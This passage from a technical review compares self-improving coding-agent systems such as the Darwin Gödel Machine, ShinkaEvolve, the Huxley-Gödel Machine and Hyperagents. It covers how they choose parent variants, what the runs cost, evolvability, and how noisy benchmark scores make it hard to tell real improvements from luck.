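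The evolved agents' improvements included an editor that could show part of a file and replace a single passage, while the original could only show or overwrite the whole file. The agents also made several attempts at a task and had another model pick the best. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two variants, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A search that built only on the best variant would have abandoned both.

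To find out what contributed to the gains, the researchers changed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best variant | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working variant | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The researchers use the last row as their main comparison for the archive, but it exaggerates the archive's value. The version in that row had to build on its latest working variant even when that variant was worse than its parent, a handicap that the Self-Improving Coding Agent doesn't have. The second row is a fairer comparison, and there the archive's advantage is about 10 points instead of 27 on SWE-bench and 8 instead of 24 on Polyglot.

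These figures come from few runs. The SWE-bench curve appears to come from a single run, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeats of the altered versions. They ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is consistent with scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. The 8-point advantage over always modifying the best variant is larger than this spread, but it is a difference of only four tasks, and the alternative was run only once.

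The versions also ran for the same number of iterations but on different budgets. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each. Much of the difference probably came from testing. In the full system, 41 of 80 new variants (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 (32.5%) in those two versions. Testing one variant on 60 tasks costs $350, so testing 41 costs about $14,000 and testing 26 costs about $9,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls, but they did not spend another $12,000 on each cheaper version to check whether it had stalled.

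### Exposure to the private tests

On SWE-bench, the model that diagnosed failures saw the private tests that decide whether a task counts as solved. The agents did not see these tests while working, but a diagnosis could still have passed on details of the correct answers, and the search then scored the modified agent on the same tasks.

Zhang and colleagues reply that they inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorized solutions. Their prompt also asked for improvements not specific to any repository. They add that the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks. This is the stronger argument because it doesn't depend on whether they missed something in the logs.

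| Evolved on | What changed in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Model changed to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Benchmark changed to Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Benchmark changed to SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Model changed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
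| Polyglot | Model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gain on Polyglot is the best answer to the concern about private tests. An agent that had only absorbed answers about Django and Sphinx would not have doubled its score on other tasks in six languages. The results from changing only the model are weaker evidence, because the agent still attempts SWE-bench tasks. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, and its gains with the two Claude models come to about three tasks out of 225.

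Newer models have overtaken the 50.0% score. By November 2025, Live-SWE-agent's simple starting agent could beat it without any evolution.

### ShinkaEvolve

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) evolves programs that solve particular problems and aims to do so with few tests. It tries to avoid wasted attempts by choosing parents carefully, rejecting near-copies, and learning which language models make the best changes.

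The system picks an island at random and then a parent from that island. It can choose the parent by rank, giving the program in place *r* a chance proportional to 1/*r*^α. When α is 0, every program has the same chance, and as α grows, the search comes closer to always using the best. With four programs and α = 1, the chances are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. With α = 2, the best program's chance rises to 70%.

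The alternative modifies the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule by setting the sigmoid's midpoint to the population's median score, so the rule still distinguishes between programs when they all score well. With the same slope of 10 and a median of 0.85, a program scoring 0.9 would get about 1.6 times the weight of one scoring 0.8, compared with 1.03 times under the original rule.

Before testing a new program, ShinkaEvolve converts its code into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares this with the embeddings of other programs on the island. If the closest match has a similarity above 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If not, ShinkaEvolve rejects the program without running it.

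Several language models write the changes, and a *bandit algorithm* decides how often to use each model. It favours models that have worked well but still tries the others occasionally. A model's reward for a change is e^*d* − 1, where *d* is the gain over the parent or the initial program, whichever scored higher. If there is no gain, the reward is zero. Before the system normalizes the rewards, ten gains of 0.1 earn a total reward of 1.05, while a single gain of 1 earns 1.72. The formula therefore favours models that occasionally make large improvements.

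Lange and colleagues tested these choices on the problem of packing 26 non-overlapping circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Always modifying the best program produced fast gains at first, but progress soon levelled off, while the weighted rule kept improving. Starting from the initial program every time did worst. Rejecting near-copies helped substantially, though asking a language model for a second opinion added little. The benefit of the bandit algorithm is less clear, because Lange and colleagues call its advantage over a fixed mix of models slight in one place and significant in another.

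ShinkaEvolve found a better arrangement of circles than AlphaEvolve's after testing only 150 programs. But its prompt included expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and edges. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found that ShinkaEvolve reached the same result in all three runs with these hints and in one of three runs without them.

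### Choosing with fewer tests

SIFT (*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*; Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) tries to reduce the cost of choosing parents by asking a language model which of two agents looks better. It compares each new agent's code with that of up to ten leading agents. The model is not given the benchmark tasks or results. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, compared with $6 for a test on 50 Polyglot tasks.

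SIFT combines the pairwise judgments with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength θ and assumes that agent *i* beats agent *j* with probability θ*ᵢ*/(θ*ᵢ* + θ*ⱼ*). It then picks parents by their rank in these comparisons, their rank on the benchmark, and how often it has already picked each one. Until an agent has been tested, SIFT uses its parent's score in place of its own, so the search can continue before the test finishes.

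SIFT started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent and reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 modifications, for about $150. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, all above the 30.7% that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after 80 modifications. Both systems' agents used the same model to solve tasks, but SIFT used newer models to write and judge the changes, so part of the gain may come from those models.

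*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) removes task scores from the search. Its system, ELITE, makes several different changes to copies of the same parent. A language model then reads the results, works out which changes are compatible, and writes a single descendant that combines them. If the descendant fails simple checks that it runs, the system keeps the parent.

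On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the first agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, a lead of less than one task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a parent partly by its descendants, reached 88.3%, a lead of less than two tasks. ELITE took only about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine and a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. In this experiment, benchmark-guided selection added very little to what a capable model could achieve by reading and combining code. However, performance collapsed without the checks.

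*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) instead lets the language model choose the parent. The model picks an ancestor, predicts how a change will help, and states what result would prove that prediction wrong. The system keeps several of the resulting versions and can rewrite its own strategy for choosing them. It gained 39.3 percentage points on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, but nothing on the much harder game NetHack. These figures compare the final scaffold with the first one, so they don't show how much the choice of ancestors contributed.

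### Comparisons at equal budget

Keeping a population of variants is worth the cost only if a simpler method with the same budget would do worse. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with altered versions of itself, so their comparison doesn't show whether a much simpler method would have done as well. Gideoni and colleagues tested two such methods.

- *Independent sampling* asks a language model for many programs and keeps the best.
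- *Sequential conditioned sampling* generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random subset of those that ran, and asks for another batch. It repeats this for a few rounds.

Sequential sampling has variation and inheritance, but it does not use scores to choose which programs the next round builds on. Comparing it with score-based selection therefore directly tests whether choosing parents by score helps.

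On nine mathematical problems, each method had $20 per problem and the same prompts without expert hints. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling matched or beat it on four. On ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialized evolutionary system, on six, while independent sampling beat it on only two. Building on earlier programs therefore seems to help on some longer tasks, even without selecting them by score.

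One weakness of the comparison is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem. Its lead over sequential sampling on the circle problem was also tiny, 2.63598 to 2.63590. How the researchers stated a problem could matter more than which method they used. For one inequality, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all of them reached 0.3482 after the researchers restated the problem.

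Gideoni and colleagues also had each system design scaffolds for competition mathematics. ShinkaEvolve's original experiment had produced a scaffold with three "experts", three reviews and a final editor. In repeated tests, its scaffold did no better than the best of 50 independent samples. Both did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had picked scaffolds whose scores were partly due to luck, so a better way of choosing parents would still have relied on unreliable scores.

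*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffold evolution with repeated attempts on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every method except the single-attempt baseline was allowed five attempts per task. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests that determine success. In the other, it received feedback from the tests, which were also used to select a successful attempt when attempts were independent. The table gives averages over three models.

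| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Revising the scaffold separately for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

The column with tests favours independent attempts, because a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed. By that standard, scaffold evolution reached 79.0%, below 82.0% for independent attempts and 87.1% for attempts that built on each other. It also did not help on new tasks. After evolution on 45 tasks and selection on another 10, the average on the remaining 34 was 63.2%, the same as with the original scaffold.

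These results are a warning about scaffold evolution in general, but they don't test an archive, because the method revised a single scaffold over five rounds and never developed several branches. The tasks may also have left little room for improvement, since the original scaffold already solved over two thirds of them with just a command line. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the remaining failures came from the model's limits.

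The result was the opposite on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games. With Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that could revise its scaffold while playing scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for one that kept trying with a fixed scaffold. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agents wrote tools for comparing frames and marking routes, and they got detailed feedback as they played. But each agent was adapting to a single game with no rival variants, so this is evidence for learning within an agent, not for keeping a population.

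Two other comparisons give little support to elaborate searches. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) found no significant difference on ALFWorld at equal budget. Structured scaffold evolution solved 65.7% of tasks, while simpler prompt evolution and the unchanged scaffold both solved 64.2%. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) advises dividing a fixed budget among several independent searches instead of running one long one. This would protect against the path dependence that Robeyns and colleagues saw, without requiring a sophisticated rule for choosing parents.

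Comparing methods at equal search budgets omits one advantage of evolution. An agent can reuse an improved scaffold on later tasks, whereas repeated attempts cost extra on every task. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, one SWE-bench attempt costs about $5.80, so making five attempts instead of one adds about $23 per task. A $22,000 run would pay for itself after about 940 tasks if the evolved agent improved results as much as repeated attempts would and cost no more to run than the original. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents cost more per task than its first one, probably in part because they had evolved to make several attempts themselves.

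## Present performance and capacity for further improvement

Most rules for choosing a parent select variants by their own results, on the assumption that an agent that solves more tasks will also have better descendants. This assumption can fail because a change that raises an agent's score can also make further improvement difficult, and a lower-scoring agent may be easy to improve. Researchers call an agent's capacity for improvement *evolvability*.

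### Evolvability

In *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, Altenberg (1994) defined evolvability as a population's ability to produce variants fitter than any that already exist. In genetic programming, programs exchange blocks of code. Altenberg gave each block a *constructional fitness*, which depends on how likely the block is to improve a program when added to it. This differs from the fitness of programs that already contain the block. Blocks that often help when added tend to spread, so a population can become better at producing improvements even though selection acts only on how well programs perform.

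Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, traced evolvability to how a design is written down. In 1959, Richard Friedberg tried to evolve programs by mutating their code, but the mutated programs behaved almost randomly. Koza later succeeded by recombining whole branches of a program's structure. Both used selection, but only Koza's changes produced improvements often enough for selection to be effective.

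Wagner and Altenberg also distinguished *variation*, the differences that exist in a population now, from *variability*, the tendency to vary. Variability is like solubility, which sugar has even when it is dry. Two agents with the same score can therefore differ in how they respond to change. If one keeps its prompt, tools and retry logic in separate files and the other mixes them in a single function, a change to the retry logic is more likely to break the second agent's tools. Wagner and Altenberg expected this separation, called modularity, to improve evolvability because it limits how much one change interferes with other functions.

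According to the biologist Andreas Wagner (2022), it is still a difficult question whether natural selection can favour evolvability itself. The designer of an evolutionary algorithm can favour it directly by choosing parents whose descendants perform well. Selecting for evolvability matters most when agents edit their own code, because their evolvability then also depends on how well they choose and make edits.

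### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents in this way. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, define an agent's *clade metaproductivity* (CMP) as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the budget runs out:

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)]

Here *a*′ ranges over *a* and all its eventual descendants, and *U* is the share of tasks that an agent solves. Nobody can measure this during the search, because it depends on descendants that don't exist yet. The system estimates it by pooling the test results of the clade so far:

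estimated CMP(*a*) = successes in the clade / all tests in the clade

Suppose agent X solves 40% of its tasks but its descendants solve only 20%, while agent Y solves 30% and its descendants solve 45%. These rates come from 20 tests of each agent and 40 of each group of descendants.

| Agent | Own tests | Descendants' tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
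| Y | 6 of 20 (30%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

If X and Y are the only candidates, a search that always modifies the higher scorer picks X. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would pick X 69% of the time if both had the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick Y.

It chooses by *Thompson sampling*. For each clade, it draws a plausible success rate from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, then modifies the agent whose clade has the highest draw. Draws vary more for clades with few tests, so those clades still get chosen sometimes. In the example, Y has the higher draw about 94% of the time. Before either agent had descendants, X would have had the higher draw about 74% of the time, because the search relies only on agents' own scores until their descendants have been tested.

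The system explores less as the budget runs down, because it multiplies both Beta parameters by the total budget divided by what remains, which narrows the distributions. With half the budget left, Y's chance would be about 98%. In a real run, the descendants are also candidates, and a child of Y with good results could easily beat Y.

The estimate averages results across a clade, although CMP depends on the best descendant. If a clade has one agent that solves 80% of its tasks and nine that solve 10%, testing them equally gives an estimate of 17%. The system reduces this underestimate by testing agents one task at a time and using Thompson sampling on their own results to choose which to test next. If the best agent receives 55 tests and the others receive five each, the estimate rises to about 49%.

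Testing one task at a time also spreads the budget over more agents. The system makes a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 55 agents after 800 tests, whereas giving every agent 60 tests would cover only 13.

### The theorem about the Gödel machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that knowing the true CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. The theorem needs several assumptions:

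- Only the performance of the final agent counts.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result doesn't depend on when it takes a test or what happened before.
- The machine fully knows the function that measures performance.
- Proofs cost nothing, and each modification uses one unit of a known, finite budget.

In this simplified setting, the machine always holds one parent and one child. It continues with one of them and cannot return to the other. The value of continuing with an agent is therefore the expected performance of the agent the machine finally keeps, which will be either that agent or one of its descendants. This value is the agent's CMP, so comparing the two CMPs gives the same decision as the proof would.

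The theorem's assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard. Schmidhuber's machine runs only once, and the time it spends on proofs is time it could have spent earning reward. The theorem also requires the true CMP, which the Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate. The theorem gives a good reason to consider an agent's descendants, but it does not guarantee that pooling their test results finds the best agent.

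### Measured results

Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested how well different guides predict improvement. In the finished search trees, they found the best score among each agent's descendants and calculated how closely each method's guide correlated with it. For the clade estimate, they left out the agent itself and the branch containing the best descendant, since including that branch would have put the score being predicted into the estimate. The weighted correlations count an agent more heavily if its prediction used more tests.

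| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score was thus a weak predictor of its descendants' performance. The clade estimate did better in every column, but its advantage on SWE-bench was small without the weighting. Each method was also evaluated on the tree it had grown, so the figures don't compare the predictors on the same agents.

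In the main comparison, all three methods started from the same agent and had up to 800 tests on each benchmark.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified subset | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

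The Huxley-Gödel Machine solves only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The time saving is much larger, but part of it comes from running tests and modifications in parallel, which another method could also do.

A longer run, which used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 new tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, the evolved agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people. The improvement over the ancestor carried over to new tasks, but the claim of human-level design rests on a lead of one task over SWE-agent.

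These results date from 2025, and the Mendel Gödel Machine has since outperformed the method in its own tests. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that still uses the clade estimate and Thompson sampling to choose which agent to test.

### What writes the changes

An agent's descendants depend on both the agent and whatever modifies it. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a fixed designer called a meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new idea, and writes it as a function that carries out a task. The meta agent reviews the design twice for novelty, then tests it on validation tasks and makes up to five attempts to fix any errors. The new agent joins the archive, and the cycle repeats.

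The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents modify themselves, but a fixed step still determines what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too by combining a task agent and a meta agent in one program. The meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including itself.

| System | What makes the change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | A separate designer | The designer and the search loop |
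| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent being modified | The step that decides what to change, parent selection and testing |
| Hyperagents | The meta agent inside the program being modified | Parent selection and testing |

Zhou's Hierarchical Self-Improvement differs in which parts the system can change. One layer rewrites the scaffold and another rewrites the first layer's strategy, but the code that runs the top layer stays frozen. All of these systems keep the model's weights fixed, so none of them can rewrite everything that affects its performance.

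### Hyperagents across different tasks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues began with a task agent that made a single model call and a meta agent with tools for running commands and editing files. After 80 iterations, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark had risen from 8.4% to 26.7%. The original Darwin Gödel Machine made a similar gain, from 14.2% to 30.7%, so making the improvement procedure editable showed no clear benefit in coding.

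The researchers then evolved agents for two other jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions, which define what a simulated four-legged robot should learn. During evolution, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test results over five runs of 100 iterations.

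| Version | Paper decisions | Robot score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 59% | 0.348 |

The full Hyperagents system did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. Its evolved agents usually wrote reward functions that made the robot jump, while agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote ones that only made it stand tall. But the difference between the two systems' scores was not statistically significant. The main advantage of Hyperagents was that nobody had to adapt it to the new tasks.

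The scores of 0% exaggerate the improvement. The initial agent scored 0% on papers because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guessing would score about 50%, so learning the right format could account for much of the rise to 71%. The version without an archive also had to build on its latest agent even when that agent was worse than an earlier one, a handicap also present in the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison.

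### Moving the improvement procedure to a new task

A task agent can improve even if the procedure for improving it has not. To test the procedure separately, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent, let it generate up to 50 new task agents, and selected the best one on validation tasks. Its gain over the starting agent on the test is called *improvement@50*.

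The hyperagent transferred from each earlier run was the one whose descendants had improved most over it, with less credit for improvements that came many generations later. This method selected for evolvability, not for the highest score.

| Moved from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
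| Meta agent only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Since the meta agent had never worked on mathematics grading, this is strong evidence that the system had learned something about improving agents. The task agents again started at zero because of their output format, but there are four possible grades, so random answers in the right format would score only about 25%.

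The evolved meta agents had acquired tools for tracking their work. One recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while generation 64 was more balanced. The next change overcorrected, according to a later note, and made the agent accept 94% of papers.

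### Predicting the effect of a change

*Predict Before You Modify* (October 2026) adds a forecasting program, the Improvement Dynamics Model, to Hyperagents. The program calls a language model with fixed weights, and the system can edit the program's code and instructions.

1. The meta agent drafts a change to the parent.
2. The forecaster estimates how the changed agent will do on each task. It distinguishes, for example, a wrong answer from a missing one, which would get the same score but need different repairs.
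3. If the predicted score, corrected for the forecaster's usual bias, is below the parent's, the meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the draft.
4. The system tests the new agent, whatever the forecast, and saves the prediction with the result.

Every five generations, the meta agent also writes a new version of the forecaster. The new version replaces the old one only if it makes better predictions on the next five changes. The main measure of a forecast is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% has a loss of 0.04 if the agent solves the task and 0.64 if it fails.

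The reported gain of up to 46% over Hyperagents comes from Polyglot, where the best score so far, averaged over 40 generations, was 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 without it. This average is higher when a system finds a good agent early. Forecasting takes extra computation, and the advantage fell to 10.9% when both systems used the same number of tokens. On paper review, the advantage was 5.9% when both systems ran for the same number of generations.

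The evidence from new tasks is more persuasive. On 166 Polyglot tasks kept out of the search, the final agents improved by a median of 13.25 percentage points (22 tasks) with the forecaster and 5.42 points (nine tasks) without it. Revising every draft with a forecast also worked better than revising every draft without one, so revision alone doesn't explain the benefit. The method still tests every agent, so it saves money only by getting more improvement from each test.

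### Better coding and better self-modification

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the premise that modifying an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* treats higher coding scores as evidence of both abilities. The system did worse when its first agent wrote every modification, which is some support for this.

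In a coding task, someone else describes what to change, but a self-improving agent must also work out which of its own behaviors cause failures and choose a remedy that will help on other tasks. The low correlations between agents' scores and their descendants' best scores suggest that self-improvement takes more than coding ability, even on coding benchmarks, although random error in the scores also lowers these correlations.

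*VeRO* (2026) offers a more direct example of how a capable model can be poor at improving agents. In its experiments, language models optimized agents for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps. GPT-5.2 worked on agents built on four different models and lowered the score of each by 1 to 8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised three of the four scores and lowered one.

Outside coding, there is less reason to assume that an agent that performs its task well is also good at improving itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a poetry-writing agent that could become a better poet without getting better at editing its own code. Even a good improver may make changes that the agent cannot use. Zhou cites work that separates the ability to produce useful scaffold changes from the ability to benefit from them.

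### Whether gains compound

People use "compound" for two patterns of improvement. Gains accumulate if each round of work adds, say, two points to an agent's score, and they accelerate if successive rounds of the same length add two, three and then four and a half points because the improver is getting better. A rising score alone doesn't establish acceleration, which is the stronger claim.

In the improvement@50 experiment, an evolved meta agent achieved more than the original with the same number of attempts, which is one step of the process that acceleration requires. A longer experiment gave weaker evidence. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 64% and those starting from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred procedure gave the search a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised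 the final score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

Diminishing returns make it harder for self-improvement to accelerate. In *VeRO*, the largest gains for a simple agent on three benchmarks were 11.5%, 10.5% and 13.3%, but only 6.9%, 5.6% and 4.5% for a more sophisticated one. Each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find, so the system making the improvements has to get better to maintain the same pace.

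In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether gains accumulate when new tasks arrive. They compared GEPA, Meta Harness (which has a coding agent edit the scaffold) and RELAI-VCL, a product of the company where all three researchers work. Each method had 200 trial runs to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, then received ten more tasks and another 200 runs. In every test, the agent attempted each task twice.

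| Method | First 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, before round 2 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

RELAI-VCL rejects any change that makes the agent worse on tasks it could already solve. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that this also favors general improvements over narrow tricks, since a change that helps one task without harming others is more likely to be general. GEPA's prompt, by contrast, grew from five lines to 103 and then 195, and came to include lessons about particular tasks.

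The absolute differences are small. On all 22 tasks, GEPA's agent had one fewer success in 44 attempts than the original, and RELAI-VCL's second round added two successes. The totals also imply that on the ten new tasks, before round 2, Meta Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and RELAI-VCL in 13. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that checking for regressions made the first round's changes more general. It also provides no evidence about acceleration, because the three methods improved the agent but not themselves.

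Strict regression control can also discard stepping stones, such as the earlier agent that needed a new prompt before its new file editor could help. One solution is to apply the check only when choosing an agent for use, and to keep temporarily worse variants in the archive.

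## Telling a better variant from a lucky one

The same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random, so its score varies from test to test. If these chance differences are larger than the real differences between variants, a search mostly picks lucky parents, and its lineages change at random instead of improving. The equivalent process in biology is *genetic drift*, in which a population changes because of luck in which individuals reproduce.

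### How much luck a score contains

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The standard error of its score, the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate, is √(0.4 × 0.6/60) = 0.063, or about 6 points. The agent would score below 34% or above 46% in roughly one test in three. If a second agent has a true rate of 43%, testing each agent once will rank them correctly only about 63% of the time.

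The error grows when a search keeps the best of many scores. If 20 variants all have a true rate of 40%, the highest score will average about 52%, and with 80 variants about 55%. The winner looks 12 or 15 points better than average, although all the variants are equally good.

In a search using SIFT, the method that uses a language model to compare agents' code, the first agent solved 14 of 50 Terminal-Bench tasks and the top scorer solved 19. The gain disappeared when Fu and colleagues ran both agents three times on all 89 tasks. The top scorer averaged 25.0 and the first agent 26.0.

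Selection turns into drift when test noise is much larger than the real differences between variants. Suppose the true rates of a group of variants have a standard deviation of 2 points and the test adds noise of 6.3 points. Real differences then account for 2²/(2² + 6.3²), or about 9%, of the variance in scores. A parent that scores 10 points above average is probably less than 1 point better than average, and its children don't inherit the other 9 points, which are luck.

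A few more tests per decision can greatly change how well selection preserves parts of an agent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives Self-Evolution*, tracked particular components of an agent as it was rewritten. When each decision used three games, accepted rewrites lost these components about as often as they would have with no selection (0.96 times). When each decision used ten games, they lost them only 0.14 times as often as with no selection.

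### The Resolution Hypothesis

In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (November 2026), the largest study of this problem, Ren's team proposed that agent evolution stalls because noisy tests can't identify improvements, not because language models fail to suggest any. They call the smallest true improvement that a test can reliably distinguish from noise the test's *resolution*.

They ran seven methods with up to six models on four benchmarks, for a total of 1,030 evolution runs and over 2.1 million test attempts. Four of the methods evolve text, including GEPA and ReasoningBank, and three evolve the scaffold. Repeating everything let the researchers split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

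Var(score) = σ² + τ²

Here σ is the evaluation noise, the spread in scores when the same evolved agent takes the test repeatedly, and τ is the spread in true quality among agents from separate runs of one method. When GEPA ran on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, σ was 3.6 points and τ was 6.0, so the score from a single run tested once would typically be about 7 points from the method's average.

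Measured noise was usually smaller than the 6-point example suggests. An unevolved agent that averaged 72.4% on 53 Terminal-Bench tasks had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, whereas the formula that assumes equally hard tasks gives 6.1. An agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, and such tasks add little noise when every run uses the same set.

Even so, most published comparisons are too close to trust. In 171 results from nine papers, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the papers gave a variance estimate for these results, and only six results averaged over more than one evolution run. The number of runs that each method needs to establish a true difference of Δ points is

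*N* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. On Terminal-Bench, the typical standard deviation of a single run, √(τ² + σ²), is about 4.1 points. For a difference of 3.4 points, *N* is 2 × (2.8/3.4)² × 4.1² = 22.8, so each method needs 23 runs.

| Benchmark | Runs for a 1.2-point difference | Runs for 3.4 points | Runs for 6.6 points | Runs for 3.4 points if each final agent is tested many times |
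|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

Repeated testing averages out evaluation noise (σ) but not the variation in quality between evolution runs (τ). On Terminal-Bench, most of the uncertainty is evaluation noise, so testing the final agents more times saves 20 evolution runs. On ALFWorld, agents from separate runs vary more in quality, and only more runs can average that out. If each of the four text methods is run once and its final agent is tested once, the truly best method ranks first 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for a random guess.

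### Good candidates and poor choices

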